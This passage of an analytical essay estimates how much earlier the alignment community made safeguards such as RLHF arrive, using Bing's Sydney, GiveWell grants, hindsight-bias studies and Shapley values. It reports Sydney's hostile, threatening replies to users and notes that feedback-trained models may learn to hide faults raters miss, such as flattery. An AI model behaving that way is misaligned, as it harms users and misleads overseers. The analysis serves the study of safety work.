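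Imitation would plausibly fail in this way because a model that has learned from good conversations gets little practice in recovering from bad ones. Once an exchange goes wrong, the model tends to continue the pattern. Fortune quoted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who similarly said that the further a user led Bing that way, the further it moved from reality. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns.

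Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka accepted that this was possible but remained sceptical and offered to bet on it.

More has since come out about Sydney, but not enough to settle how Microsoft trained it. OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model in the summer of 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot on that model without more training. This supports the view that Microsoft left out an important step, but "more training" could mean several things.

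Other evidence suggests the opposite. The *New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had hundreds of workers compare pairs of answers from its version of GPT-4, and named the technique as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The timing is unclear from the article, so this may have happened after the scandal. On 1 March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Microsoft unit responsible, wrote that the new versions of Bing's chat used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". So Microsoft was using models trained on human feedback within a month of the product's release, and possibly from the start.

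In April 2026, Parakhin told the podcast Latent Space that Sydney's personality was deliberate. His team had put a lot of work into it and had found that a polite but slightly edgy chatbot draws people in. The first version, tested in India, didn't use an OpenAI model. Hurry doesn't explain everything either. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India posted hostile replies from Sydney on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were real, but they resembled what Roose and others saw later.

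Sydney is weak evidence about imitation. Microsoft probably used little or no human feedback at first, but it also wanted an edgy chatbot, had an unfinished model and missed or ignored early complaints. Any of these could have produced much of the behaviour. The episode is better evidence about demand, because Microsoft began to restrict and retrain the chatbot within weeks of being publicly embarrassed.

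### What other companies did next

In mid-2023, Casper and colleagues listed GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as models that relied on RLHF. Meta is a clearer example than Google of a company without roots in the alignment community, because Google owned DeepMind. Meta released Llama 2-Chat less than eight months after ChatGPT, which shows how quickly a large company could build the safeguard once it wanted to. But Meta could read OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers, so eight months is close to the minimum time this would take.

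Developers also looked for simpler methods. The RLHF Book, a textbook, covers two. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the best ones. Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses people's comparisons to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Meta used this method for Llama 3 in 2024.

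These methods can't count as independent inventions, though they make human feedback look less dependent on one invention by offering several ways to learn from the same comparisons. The Stanford team derived its method from the mathematics of RLHF, including the formula from 1952, and needed the original method in order to simplify it.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, rely heavily on another kind of reward, from automatic checks such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A company that had never heard of RLHF could well have developed this method for commercial reasons. It would then have had working tools for training language models by trial and error, and adding human judgements would have been a fairly small step. Automatic checks can't entirely replace those judgements, because none exists for whether an answer is cruel or manipulative.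 Anthropic still had crowd workers choosing between answers in 2026.

### Estimating the delay

The history above is enough for a rough test of an earlier example, the claim that if nobody had taken a paid job in alignment after January 2015, the first deployed model trained on human feedback would have arrived at least a year later.

In this scenario, OpenAI still exists, Schulman still works there, and GPT-3 still appears in 2020. Christiano, Leike, Irving and their colleagues do other work. The earlier academic papers exist, but the 2017 paper and the language-model work that followed it don't. The safeguard counts as having arrived when a company releases a language model trained on people's comparisons of its answers, with results about as good as those of the first ChatGPT. This actually happened at the end of November 2022.

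The second and third steps are to estimate when another team would have started serious work and how long it would have needed. OpenAI took about four years from forming its larger team to publishing the InstructGPT paper, but for much of that time its models were weak and it had no product waiting. Meta took less than eight months with a strong model and published instructions. A team with a strong model but only the older academic papers would have needed a length of time between these two, and 15 months, about twice Meta's time, seems a fair guess.

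| Case | Assumption that drives it | Work starts | Time needed | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | GPT-3's success is enough to draw reinforcement-learning specialists to the problem | January 2022 | 15 months | April 2023 | 4 months |
| Middle | Companies start only after a chatbot trained by imitation embarrasses its maker | March 2023 | 15 months | June 2024 | 18 months |
| High | Imitation and filters satisfy companies for almost two more years, and few researchers work on the problem | January 2025 | 24 months | January 2027 | 49 months |

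The dates in the table are judgements. The starting dates differ by three years and the building times by only nine months, so better evidence about when companies would have become interested would improve the estimate most. Internal documents from Google or Meta for 2021 and 2022 would be especially useful, because they could show whether anyone there was already proposing to train language models this way.

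The low case follows Christiano's argument about Schulman, but Schulman worked beside the people who had developed the technique, so what he did there is a poor guide to what he would have done without them. The middle case gives weight to the lack of independent versions before ChatGPT and assumes that a failure like Sydney's would have changed companies' minds. It also assumes that someone would have released a popular chatbot without human feedback at about the same time, which Christiano thought likely and Habryka doubted.

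The high case depends on imitation being good enough to sell. It follows from Christiano's argument that if imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, companies have less reason to look for anything better, so RLHF might have arrived years later, but the delay would also have mattered less. A long delay that left people much less safe would require imitation to satisfy customers while failing in ways they didn't notice. That could have happened with a subtle fault such as flattery, but hardly with threats and insults.

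The middle case looks most likely, and the delay would more likely have been under 18 months than far over it. Several companies had strong language models by 2023, and Google already had staff collecting human ratings of chatbot replies. The claim of at least a year's delay is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The exposure gap grows by less than this if AI itself would also have come later. Christiano's and Habryka's figures for ChatGPT, 1 to 16 weeks, give a rough range for that lag, assuming dangerous abilities would have been delayed as much as advanced AI in general. The gap then grows by 14 to 18 months in the middle case. In the low case, subtracting Habryka's 16 weeks removes almost the whole delay.

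Removing the community entirely would change the answer more than any of these adjustments. In Manheim's story of such a world, companies don't train their models on human preferences until 2026, more than three years late. Much of that delay is because chatbots that anyone would want to train this way also arrive late.

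## Speedup or enablement: what an earlier safeguard is worth

Training on human feedback might have come 18 months later without the alignment community, but we still need to judge how much those 18 months were worth. One critic told Christiano that if other people would have developed the technique anyway, the early work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that by the same reasoning, nobody who scaled up language models had any effect on AI, because someone else would have done that too. Christiano thinks most work in science and engineering matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner.

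A *speedup* is a contribution that brings forward a result that would have arrived anyway. *Enablement* is a contribution that makes possible a later result that would otherwise not have arrived, or not in a comparable form. The difference is one of degree. If a nonprofit's absence would have delayed a monitoring technique by two years, its work was a speedup. With a forty-year delay, the work would strictly still be a speedup, but everyone who deployed a model in those years would have gone without the technique. And if other people would have built a monitor two years later that caught only a tenth as much, the wait for a good one might have been decades. Stating the length of the delay and the quality of the substitute is usually more informative than arguing about the label.

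The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example near each end of the scale in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world. It was *overdetermined*, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it, so the first farmers only made it happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, which makes it a better candidate for enablement. But people who had seen an alphabet had no reason to invent one, just as researchers drop a project when someone else publishes first. We therefore can't be sure that the alphabet would have come much later without its inventors.

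### Harm per month times months gained

The simplest estimate of what a speedup is worth is

value = harm prevented per month × months gained

If a chatbot's filter prevents 2,000 serious incidents a month and arrives 18 months early, its early arrival prevents 36,000 incidents. Only those 18 months count, so the estimate has to use the monthly rate from that period. If 2,000 is today's rate and the chatbot had a tenth of its present users then, the early arrival would have prevented about 3,600.

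GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses this kind of calculation for health programmes. In January 2022 it recommended a grant of about $5 million to PATH, a nonprofit, to help introduce a malaria vaccine in parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. GiveWell expected Gavi, an international vaccine fund, to support the vaccine there from January 2024. With the grant, vaccination could start in January 2023, so the estimated benefit was about one extra year of vaccination. GiveWell thought the vaccine would reduce malaria cases among the children who received it by about 31% a year for four years. On a rough estimate, the grant did 16 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to very poor people.

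GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) compares the grant's results with these expectations. Malawi began in November 2022, Ghana in February 2023 and Kenya in March 2023, on average within weeks of the forecast. GiveWell (2026), in a wider review of such grants, was fairly confident that the grant brought the rollout forward by 12 months. There was good evidence that the rollout would otherwise have come later, although nobody could observe this directly. The World Health Organization and its partners had drawn up timelines with and without the money, and a member of Gavi's staff had confirmed that Gavi couldn't help before December 2023.

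Such evidence is often missing. GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* explains a 2021 grant of about $7 million to an organisation that helps governments ban the pesticides people most often use in suicides. GiveWell assumed that the organisation's work would bring the bans forward by nine years. It started from ten years, its default for policy changes, and subtracted one because some countries were already moving towards regulation. GiveWell estimated that the grant was about 50 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but called the nine-year figure very uncertain. If the benefit is proportional to the number of years, assuming three years instead would reduce the estimate from 50 to about 17.

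Safeguards are more like the pesticide bans than the vaccine, because usually no other organisation had set a date for introducing them. The estimates for human feedback ranged from 4 to 49 months, so its value under the simple formula varies by a factor of about twelve before anyone has estimated the harm.

### When the harm comes after a threshold

The formula assumes that harm is spread fairly evenly over time, which is reasonable for insults and abusive messages. It fits biological weapons less well, because a model poses almost no danger until it is good enough to help someone make one, and then the danger could be very large. In the following invented case, models become good enough in January 2027, and without a safeguard someone uses one in a serious attack that April. In every row, the community brings the safeguard forward by six months.

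| Safeguard with the community | Safeguard without it | What the six months are worth |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | July 2025 | Nothing, because the safeguard is ready in time either way |
| January 2027 | July 2027 | Nearly everything, because only the earlier safeguard prevents the attack |
| January 2028 | July 2028 | Nothing against this attack, though it may prevent a later one |

Nobody knows the month of the attack in advance. If it is equally likely to come in any month of a ten-year period, a six-month speedup has a 6 in 120, or 5%, chance of putting the safeguard in place before an attack that would otherwise have come first, and a twelve-month speedup has a 10% chance. The simple formula therefore works again as an average over the possible dates. It is less accurate when people know something about the timing. In 2015, six months' progress on a weapons filter was almost certain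 to have no direct effect, but the same six months would be worth far more just before a model reached the threshold.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) makes a related point about progress in general. If Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have done so soon afterwards, so the effect of getting it early didn't last. But an early advance can have a lasting effect if it comes before an irreversible decision. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is irreversible because the company can't recall the copies. So a test that reveals a dangerous ability a week before publication is worth much more than one that reveals it a week after.

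### Knock-on effects

An early safeguard can also bring forward the work that builds on it. This was one of Christiano's main reasons for working on human feedback before companies needed it. Once the basic method worked, researchers could move on to supervising AI on tasks where people can't easily judge the result. Other researchers are also easier to interest in a method's weaknesses when they can see it fail. Two of the proposed next steps were debate, in which models argue opposing sides and a person judges, and decomposition, which breaks a hard question into parts that people can check. Both could reuse much of the tooling for learning from human judgements.

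How much time an earlier safeguard saves depends on what else the later work needs, since that work can't start until its last prerequisite arrives. Suppose a safeguard comes in 2019 instead of 2022, and the follow-up work also needs models that appear in 2021. The follow-up work can then start in 2021 instead of 2022, so having the safeguard three years earlier saves one year.

```
Start of follow-up work = the later of (safeguard, models)

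With the early safeguard:     later of 2019 and 2021 = 2021
Without the early safeguard:  later of 2022 and 2021 = 2022
```

Although the safeguard arrives three years earlier, the follow-up work starts only one year earlier, because the models it needs don't exist for the first two years. It would have started three years earlier if the models had appeared in 2018, and no earlier if they had appeared in 2023. Ord makes the same point about civilisation as a whole in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024): if only some kinds of progress move ahead, the others may hold them back.

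Something like this happened with human feedback. Christiano had expected debate and decomposition to give interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but later judged that they needed models about a hundred times larger. Most of the follow-up work went badly on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop human feedback and meanwhile worked on problems suited to small models. Christiano found this the most convincing argument that the early work had little impact.

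The earlier estimates for human feedback show how much the wait could matter. Suppose GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model good enough for the follow-up work, and would have come out on the same date without the alignment community. Suppose also that the work needed a finished version of human feedback, which in reality existed by November 2022.

| Case | Human feedback arrives without the community | Delay of human feedback | Delay of follow-up work |
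|---|---|---|---|
| Low | April 2023 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Middle | June 2024 | 18 months | 15 months |
| High | January 2027 | 49 months | 46 months |

Most of the knock-on effect disappears in the low case but remains in the middle case, though only if GPT-4 was good enough for the follow-up work. If that work needed a model from the summer of 2024, it would not have been delayed in the middle case. The years of practice before 2023 may still have helped, because the researchers who had already built one such system were better prepared to build the next.

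Under this rule, the time gained can shrink from one project to the next but can't grow. This is compatible with the blog post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, which argues that taking a small step slightly earlier can have large effects later, because progress often follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first. If a field's yearly output doubles every two years and the field starts a year early, it stays exactly one year ahead, but its output at any later date is about 41% higher than it would have been, and the absolute difference keeps growing.

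A field's lead grows only if the field also moves faster, perhaps because the early result attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else. Ord calls a fixed lead an "advancement" and a permanent increase in pace a "speed-up". A field that works 10% faster is a year ahead after ten years and keeps gaining. Ord doubts that one group often causes such an increase, because if the faster pace would have come anyway, starting it early produces only a fixed lead. An estimator who claims that an early safeguard transformed a field should therefore be able to point to the extra people or money it brought in.

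### Whether safety research has to wait for frontier models

If most safety research needs the newest models, those models will usually be the last prerequisite to arrive, and an early safeguard will do little to bring forward the work that follows. Leaders of AI companies have argued that safety and capability go together because some dangers, such as deception, appear only in strong models and some safeguards work only on them. In 2023 Anthropic gave the need to study frontier models as a major reason for its existence, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

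Critics see this as an excuse for building more powerful AI. They think researchers could make a lot of progress with theory and older models, while each new frontier model adds dangers faster than solutions. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that progress in capabilities was running vastly ahead of progress in alignment, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said that the gap is growing.

The yearly Shallow Reviews of Technical AI Safety, which list research in the field, let us check part of this. One researcher took 521 papers and blog posts from the reviews for 2023 to 2025 and had a language model judge how much each one's main result depended on frontier models. The model could score 477 of them. The last column covers the 25% with the most citations per year.

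| Role of frontier models | All scored work | Most cited work |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed: theory, or older and smaller models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Helpful: stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Necessary for the main result | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The usefulness of frontier models varied by subject. They were unnecessary for all 43 papers on theory and for 86.5% of those on interpretability. In evaluations and benchmarks, stronger models helped with 62.5% of the papers. Control and monitoring had the largest share of papers that required frontier models, at 8.9%. This makes sense because it is hard to test a method for containing a dangerous model on one that is too weak to cause harm.

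These labels are rough. The researcher checked ten by hand and chose a different label for five, though never more than one step away on the four-point scale. The reviews also leave out unpublished work inside AI companies, which probably depends most on the newest models. But even among papers with an author at a frontier company, only 6.1% needed frontier models, so the strong version of the companies' claim looks wrong.

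Safety research may still have depended on progress in AI. One paper in the first row of the table used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. That model was well behind the frontier when the paper appeared in 2024, but it would have been among the best in the world in 2019. The prerequisite calculation should therefore use the date when good enough models became available to researchers, which is often later than when a leading company first had one.

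The change over time suggests that some models did make new work possible. From 2019 to 2022, 88.0% of papers did not need frontier models. That share fell to 61.3% in 2023 and has changed little since. It probably fell because researchers could now experiment on capable chatbots. Developers had trained many of those chatbots on human feedback, so that safeguard may have been a prerequisite for later safety research, as Christiano had hoped. But chatbots trained by imitation might have served almost as well.

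People's choices probably determine much of the timing of interpretability research. Without the community that chose to work on it, the monitors that depend on it could have been delayed by nearly as long as it would have taken others to become interested. The timing of dangerous-capability tests depends more on the models, because there is little to measure until a model can do something dangerous.

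### Which version becomes the standard

Early work can also determine what form a safeguard takes. The system card descends from the model card, which came from the AI ethics field. Without that field, AI companies would probably still have published some description of their models' tests and limits. The first one might have come out at about the same time but covered different things. The counterfactual delay would then be zero, even though the field had changed what the safeguard covered.

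Christiano similarly claimed that using human feedback early pushed developers towards a method with an adjustable reward, when they might otherwise have relied on quick fixes that were harder to change. A company that has hired people to compare answers and trained its engineers in one method has a reason to keep using it. Even direct preference optimisation relies on the same kind of comparisons.

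The form of a safeguard can matter more than its date because a standard may last for many years. Suppose that a community's filter prevents 1,000 incidents a month. Without the community, another filter would have arrived 18 months later and prevented 800 a month. Over the first ten years, the community's contribution is

18 months × 1,000 + 102 months × 200 = 38,400 incidents

More than half of this comes from the difference in quality, although it is only 200 incidents a month. The estimate assumes that nobody improves the weaker filter for ten years. If others had caught up after three years, the difference in quality would have lasted only 18 months and added 3,600 incidents.

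An early safeguard can also keep a better one from being adopted. If the later filter would have prevented 1,200 incidents a month, and the community's filter kept companies from adopting it, the second term would be negative and the total would be a loss of 2,400. Some critics of human feedback fear something similar. A model that learns from people's ratings may learn to avoid only the faults raters notice, and companies may then stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano answered that companies with badly behaved models would have turned to human feedback later, or to cruder fixes, so holding it back wouldn't have forced them to find a deeper solution. That seems right for faults customers complain about. It is less reassuring for faults that neither customers nor raters can see, because cruder fixes that left more problems visible might have kept more people looking for a deeper solution.

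### Advancing progress or changing its direction

So far, an earlier safeguard has counted as a benefit unless it displaced a better one. Ord's work shows why making all progress arrive earlier may not be a benefit. Ord imagines a graph of how well humanity is doing over time, where the area under the curve is the total value of the future, and asks what happens if all progress comes a year early.

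Suppose all progress happens a year sooner. If humanity's end date is fixed, for example by the death of the sun, people skip a year at today's level and get an extra year at the final level. If today's level is 1 and the final level is 10, the gain is 9. But if the end comes from a technology that people invent, it also comes a year sooner, and humanity just loses a year at today's level, a loss of 1. With these numbers, advancing all progress is worthwhile on average only if there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed, because at 10% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1).

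Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad, but argues that its advocates need to find out how it affects the risk of extinction, or else concentrate on advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which would change where humanity is going and not just how soon it gets there. A safeguard that arrives a year early changes the direction if the danger it guards against still arrives when it otherwise would have. If the same research also brings the danger forward by a year, the exposure gap stays the same and both arrive a year earlier.

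The distinction also affects how much can be at stake. In Ord's model, a one-year advance is worth the same whether humanity lasts another million years or another billion, unless the longer future reaches a higher final level, but the value of preventing extinction grows with the length of the future. An abuse filter that comes 18 months early spares people 18 months of abuse, however long humanity lasts. A weapons filter that comes equally early will most likely make no such difference, but in the unlikely case that it prevents extinction, its value includes everything that happens afterwards.

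## Correcting for hindsight bias and interested witnesses

Every estimate of a safeguard's value depends on someone's judgment of how long it would have been delayed, and that person already knows it arrived. This knowledge tends to make the arrival look inevitable, but imagining an alternative history in detail tends to make other outcomes look more likely than they were. Many of the best-informed people also have a stake in the answer.

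### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as having been more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments published in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, the passage had a final sentence that presented a different ending as true, so three of these groups read an ending that hadn't happened.

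| Ending of the war | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate by those told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events. In all 24 comparisons, people rated an ending as more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False endings raised the estimates too, so the increase didn't come only from what a real ending can teach people about the situation.

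In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than people who hadn't read an ending, so they were either unaware of the shift or unable to undo it. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who didn't know the ending had answered. Students who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't.

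Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 people, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12 standard deviations across all comparisons. The other failure may be an earlier report of the same study, since it also looked at depressive symptoms and its result is worded almost identically. The size of the effect in short written cases is therefore uncertain, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of settings, including patent evaluation, where examiners and courts have to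 decide whether an invention would have been obvious beforehand.

Learning how an event ended roughly doubled the odds that students in Fischhoff's study gave to that ending. Suppose that, without hindsight, someone would see a 30% chance of companies developing a certain safeguard within two years if the alignment community were absent. Hindsight that doubled the odds would raise this to 46%. If the yearly rate of success is constant, the expected delay would then fall from 5.6 years to 3.2, even though the evidence about rivals is the same.

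We know only that companies adopted the safeguard in a world that had the community. Once every company has it, we can easily assume that they would have adopted it even without the community.

Hindsight also changes which facts seem important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who weren't told the outcome rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the British won rated it at 5.78. Similarly, someone who knows that training on human feedback succeeded will notice the 2012 academic papers that led towards it and overlook the many ideas from that year that led nowhere.

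Hindsight bias can also make a community seem more important than it was. If the estimator focuses on who built the safeguard rather than on the fact that it arrived, the way it was built can seem like the only way possible.

### Why a detailed story seems too likely

The obvious remedy is to imagine how things could have gone differently, but this causes its own problem. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first printed in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to deny that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different.

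The experiments were designed to loosen such certainty. In one, experts considered how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended more violently. Some judged the probability of all the violent endings together. Others first divided the endings by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The second group rated the violent endings as more probable, although both groups were judging the same set of possibilities.

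The same thing can happen with a safeguard. Suppose an estimator gives a 40% chance that the safeguard would have been delayed by more than a year, and a 60% chance that the delay would have been shorter. The estimator is then asked about separate routes to a long delay, and might give 20% to companies being satisfied with a cheaper method, and 15% each to a lack of specialists, managers refusing to pay for human raters, and the absence of any embarrassing failure. If the routes don't overlap, these figures imply a 65% chance of a long delay. The estimator may still believe the original 60% for a short delay, which makes a total of 125%.

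Manheim's timeline of a world without early concern about AI is a good way to discover possibilities that a reader hadn't considered. But its dates and company bankruptcies make one particular history feel more probable than it is.

### What witnesses have to gain

People who worked on a safeguard know things that aren't in the published record, such as who else was asking for the data. But they may want credit for the safeguard without blame for faster AI, which gives them a reason to call their work decisive when discussing safety and to say that others would have done it anyway when discussing sales.

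This needn't be dishonest. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims undermined their preferred theory, and embraced them when they supported it.

In the 2023 dispute over human feedback, Habryka recalled people defending the work in earlier conversations by saying that it might well not happen otherwise. Habryka allowed that this memory could be wrong, and Christiano denied ever thinking that the technique would never arrive. An old email would be better evidence than either memory. In another of Fischhoff's studies, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

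Critics and bystanders have interests too. Someone who opposes AI companies has a reason to say that alignment researchers made those companies' products possible. Product staff may like to think they would have built the safeguard themselves, and a funder will prefer to hear that its grant was essential.

It helps to have each witness use the same dates when estimating the community's benefits and its blame. If human feedback would have come 18 months later without the community, then the community's work led to 18 extra months of the technique's benefits and 18 extra months of any additional sales the technique produced. A witness can still claim large benefits and little blame, but has to explain the difference. Christiano argues that companies would have adopted the technique once it mattered commercially, while researchers gained from having it earlier. This explanation is coherent,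 and it can be checked against what companies were planning and what researchers did with the extra time.

A statement against the witness's own interest usually deserves more trust, but here it is often hard to tell which statements those are. Christiano's claim that imitation would have worked nearly as well reduces both the credit and the blame for human feedback. His admission that most of the follow-up work went badly on GPT-3 is more persuasive, because it weakens the case for having started early.

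### Collecting better estimates

According to Fischhoff's 2025 review, warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. So the estimator should begin with a cut-off date and use only records written before it. For training on human feedback, the cut-off could be the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the chatbot's success is the outcome most likely to bias people's judgement. As in the search for hidden rivals, internal documents and rejected proposals are more useful than published papers, which mostly record finished work.

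The next step is to find out who thought the idea was impractical at the time. Christiano says that before 2017 many alignment researchers, like most machine-learning researchers, thought training AI on human judgements would cost too much. If so, few rivals would have been trying it, and the early work would have depended on a handful of people rather than on a belief shared by the whole alignment community.

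The peer reviews of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper provide a partial check. One of the three reviewers called the method a trivial extension of earlier work that posed no major difficulties. Another found the contribution "rather incremental" and hesitated to accept the paper. The third was enthusiastic and expected it to get a lot of attention. None objected that human feedback was impractical.

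This doesn't refute Christiano, because the reviewers had already seen the method succeed, and an idea that seemed hopeless in 2015 could look trivial once the results were known. The paper described using human feedback directly as a reward as "prohibitively expensive", which fits Christiano's memory, though its authors had a reason to stress the difficulty they had overcome. The reviews are better evidence that specialists could have built the system than that any of them were about to. Reviews of similar proposals from 2014 to 2016, written before anyone had seen the results, would be a much stronger test.

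Once the records are ready, several people should each read them and write down an estimate before any discussion. Suppose five people privately estimate delays of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 60 months, giving a median of 12. If the person who estimated 60 speaks first and the others move halfway towards that figure, the median becomes 36 and the group seems to agree more than it does. Discussion is still useful afterwards, because people may be using words differently. Christiano and Habryka seemed to disagree widely about ChatGPT's effect on investment until they found they had different totals in mind.

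Each estimator should also give reasons why the safeguard would have come soon and reasons why it would have come late, in about the same detail, and then adjust the probabilities of short and long delays until they add up to 100%. Tetlock and Belkin's criteria for counterfactuals help to weed out reasons that contradict one another or the assumed removal of the community.

The published result should be a range, with the assumption behind each end and any stake the estimators have in the result. For human feedback, the delay should be given as 4 to 49 months, not just as the middle figure of 18. If estimators with a stake gave much longer delays than those without one, both sets of figures should appear.

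### Asking a language model

A language model has no professional stake in who gets credit, and it can assess hundreds of discoveries in an afternoon. John Wentworth asked GPT-4 how much difference discoverers had made while writing *Leading The Parade*. For basically every discovery, he got the answer that the discoverer had made little difference, usually with the same generic argument that breakthroughs often occur to several people at once. These answers couldn't help distinguish Shannon's impact from that of the transistor's inventors. GPT-4's estimates of the delay did vary, however, and Wentworth found it useful for identifying possible rivals to check.

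A newer model may give more varied answers but still rely on hindsight, because its training data includes accounts of how things turned out. Anyone who asks a model about a safeguard should therefore repeat the question with the names and dates removed. If the second answer is very different, the first may have come from memory.

Another approach, proposed in *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), is to remove a result from a model along with everything that leads to it, including alternative names and intermediate steps, and then test whether the model can derive it again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried a version of this with 20 classic algorithms. They trained three models not to reveal each algorithm, then set programming problems that needed it. Without hints, there were 9 algorithms that none of the models recovered.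 All three sometimes recovered Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, but none recovered Strassen's fast way of multiplying matrices.

Blocking the models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, still reduced recovery by 19–39%, which suggests that they relied heavily on memory. But these results can't be converted into years of delay. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence of what human experts could have done. Their successes may come from traces of the algorithm that unlearning didn't remove. The problems also contained hints. One asked for a shortest-route method of a stated speed, but the people who first looked for such a method didn't know that one existed.

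A model trained only on old text never learned what happened later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. For now, talkie is too weak for much of this. When shown example computer programs, it wrote some correct new ones, but these were all single lines or small changes to the examples. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

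Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Some details of the Second World War got into Talkie, probably through documents with wrong dates or modern introductions, and its developers used Claude models to help turn it into a conversation partner.

For AI safeguards, the cut-off would have to be around 2015. Developers could train a model on text up to then and use it to identify which methods looked promising, without influence from which ones companies later adopted. But the training data would include what the alignment community had written by 2015, so the forecast would be for a world that still had the community. To estimate the delay without the community, the developers would also have to remove those writings and other people's responses to them.

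## Ranking the communities when their work overlaps

Each delay estimated so far comes from a *leave-one-out test*, which removes one community and leaves the others at work. The test goes wrong when two communities could have done the same job. Suppose communities A and B could each have brought a safeguard forward by three years without the other. Together they also bring it forward by three years, because whoever finishes second adds nothing. Removing either one alone causes no delay, because the other would have delivered the safeguard on the same date, but removing both delays it by three years.

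The *Shapley value* divides those three years between A and B by averaging what each community adds over every order in which they could join. Whichever joins first adds three years and the other adds none, so each gets an average of 1.5 years.

Now suppose that B alone would have gained only one year, while everything else stays the same.

| Years gained | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 3 | 0 | 3 |
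| B joins first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The leave-one-out figure measures what a community adds when it joins last. B adds nothing in that position, but without B, losing A would delay the safeguards by three years instead of two.

The same test can also assign too much credit. Suppose A has the only method and B has the only computers that can run it, so neither alone would have brought the safeguards any sooner. Removing either one now delays the safeguards by the full three years, and the two delays add up to six. The communities' Shapley values are 1.5 years each, the same as when A and B were perfect substitutes. A Shapley value alone therefore can't show whether a community was indispensable or redundant, and anyone who reports one should also give the leave-one-out figure.

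### Causes with a spare

When A and B could each have done the job alone, the three years are overdetermined. Philosophers have worried about such cases for decades, because we naturally think of a cause as something that makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains how David Lewis, who developed that idea most fully, treated two cases involving a pair of assassins. In the first, both shots reach the victim, and either alone would have been fatal. Lewis thought people had no clear judgement about who caused the death, so he set the case aside. In the second, which is an example of preemption, one assassin sees the other fire and holds back. Lewis counted only the assassin who fired as a cause.

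In work on safeguards, one community probably preempts another more often than both finish the same safeguard. For example, a product team might shelve its own filter after reading an alignment paper. The team never built the filter, but it could have, so the paper's absence would have caused little delay. The Shapley value treats this case the same as one where both communities finish, because it uses only what each could have achieved.

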